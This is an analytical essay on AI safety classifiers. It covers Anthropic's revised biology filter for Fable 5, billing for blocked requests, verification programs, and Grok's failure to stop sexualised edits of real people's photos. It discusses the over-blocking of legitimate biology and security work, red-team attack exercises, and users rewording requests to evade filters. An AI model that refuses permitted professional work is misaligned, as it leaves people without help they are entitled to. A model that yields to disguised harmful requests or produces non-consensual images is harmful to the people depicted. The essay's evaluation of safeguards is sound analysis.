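On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier. The company had rewritten its rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could expect fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research because it still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

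Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model makes each mistaken block less harmful to the user, a benefit the 85% figure doesn't measure. It may also give more help to someone whose request the classifier flagged correctly, though Anthropic says Opus 5 can't assist a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could.

The announcement doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that get past the classifier before or after the change. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. "Generally" could describe very different miss rates. If the old classifier missed 2 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one missed 20, both would generally trigger and fallbacks could still drop by 85%, but ten times as many dangerous requests would get through.

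Anthropic's argument about safety margins is a reason to worry about this, because if a wide margin absorbs the effect of small jailbreaks, a narrower one absorbs less. The revision may still not have reduced safety, since a classifier that is better at separating dangerous questions from homework doesn't need as wide a margin. To find out, Anthropic could run the same attack exercise against both versions and publish the results, as its researchers did for their four classifier designs.

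An outsider could at least check the other side of the claim by repeating the exam questions. That would also avoid a problem with measuring fallbacks in live traffic, where the number drops if biologists gave up on Fable 5 in June, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Anthropic's phrase "in our testing" doesn't specify whether it used live traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The new model was better at cyberattacks, so the company chose a wider safety margin in that area. Anthropic also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of task at issue in the Amazon report.

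Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks under 5.1 must have concerned cybersecurity. So by autumn, the classifiers were probably blocking programmers and security staff more often than biologists, the reverse of what the early complaints and the exam questions suggested. Anthropic, which is also the source of the reduction figures, says the new safeguards are as robust as before.

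Anthropic has some ways to find missed attacks afterwards. Since June, it has required traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. For business customers who object to having their data stored, it has been testing automated monitoring that runs on their own systems. Monitoring can find an attack that looks suspicious in hindsight, but it may miss one that resembled ordinary research throughout.

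### What a blocked request costs

A block can waste the user's time and cost them money. The rules on Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 depend on the subject and on when the block happens.

If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request when the reason is biology, distillation or AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text already written. An answer from Opus costs extra, at Opus's price, but Anthropic credits the cost of having a second model read the conversation from the beginning.

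At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a scientist who submits 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay about $2 for a request that Fable 5 doesn't answer, then pay again for Opus to answer it.

Anthropic charges for these blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge looks like a weak deterrent to anyone with money. Attackers sent 198,000 queries in the exercise against Anthropic's probe-based classifiers, where the top reward was $35,000. If each query contained 1,000 tokens, all the input would cost less than $2,000 at Fable 5's price. Charging probably does more to discourage people who send very long prompts, including researchers with a lot of documents.

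The company justifies charging in these three subjects by citing the classifiers' low false positive rates. But it counts a block as a false positive only when the classifier isn't meant to cover the blocked content. A virologist's legitimate question about a virus falls within a covered subject, so if it is blocked, the virologist is charged and the block doesn't count as a false positive.

Users and developers also face smaller inconveniences. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged text may then trigger the classifier again. Developers using the API have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise their application receives a success code and a reason for the missing answer, much as it does with Microsoft's filter.

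Users who think a block was a mistake can edit the message and retry, or send feedback. Anthropic uses the feedback to refine its classifiers, which may help later users but doesn't answer the original question.

### Access for verified professionals

If a vaccine researcher asks the same questions a weapons maker would, no classifier threshold can satisfy both the researcher and a company worried about biological weapons. Knowing more about the person asking can help. OpenAI varies its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra by account, and Anthropic has programs that give approved professionals fewer restrictions.

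According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program or a Cyber Verification Program. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to remove only the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biologists. This would limit the damage if Anthropic approved a dishonest biologist, because the cyber safeguards would still prevent that person from using the model for hacking.

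Security teams at business customers can also use Claude Security, which runs Mythos to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs but doesn't let them give the model arbitrary instructions. This works because checking one's own code is a well-defined job. Biology research is more varied, so a similar product for biologists is harder to build.

Verification helps people with an employer who can vouch for them. A student, a retired doctor or a researcher at a small foreign institute may have equally good reasons to ask but find it harder to prove them. Verification can also let the wrong people in. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and a state weapons programme could presumably find a respectable laboratory to apply on its behalf. These schemes also depend on checking identity well. Everyone lost access in the June suspension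 because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

### Grok's image edits

While Fable 5's users mostly complained of too much filtering, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had too little. Around January 2026, people used it on a large scale to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without the subjects' consent. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that xAI did essentially nothing about this until others forced it to. By his account, in late January Grok still blocked such requests only where the law required it.

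Willner has worked in content moderation for nearly two decades and co-founded Zentropi, a company that develops moderation software. He built a classifier in about an hour, using examples collected from X, to detect requests to undress or sexualise a real person in an existing image. It runs on a model with 9 billion parameters that reads a written policy. He reports that it recognises one-word commands such as "strip", euphemisms, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages, but does not flag requests for new images of fictional characters. He concludes that platforms that fail to prevent this abuse have decided not to prevent it.

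His test is weak evidence for that. The classifier performed well on the examples he used to build it, but he hadn't tried it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. His article doesn't report recall, a false positive rate, or a test on harmless edits, such as removing a background or putting a clothing shop's model in swimwear at the shop's request. He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

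Even so, he is probably right that a narrow filter would have stopped most of these requests, because people barely tried to disguise them. The abuse was also common, which makes a classifier's flags more reliable. If 2% of a million editing requests were abusive, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 19,000 of the 20,000 abusive requests and wrongly flag 9,800 others. About two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

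Users made the requests openly partly because nothing blocked them, and some would have started rewording them once a filter did. A second classifier that checked the finished picture could catch many of the reworded requests, since nudity is visible however the user asked for it. A dangerous answer about a virus is much harder for a classifier to recognise.

The regional blocks may be better evidence for Willner's view than his own experiment is. To block these requests in one country, xAI must be able to recognise them, unless it switches off image editing there entirely. If it can recognise them, applying the same filter everywhere is mainly a matter of policy. The filter would also hinder few legitimate users compared with a biology filter, because hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

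The Grok abuse became widely known partly because examples appeared on X, where Willner and others could collect them, whereas conversations with Fable 5 are private. If Fable 5's classifier misses a request for help with a pathogen, the user has no reason to report it, and the miss is counted only if Anthropic's later monitoring finds it. Users whose harmless questions are blocked have good reason to complain. Public use therefore produces far better evidence about over-blocking than about the harm that filters let through.
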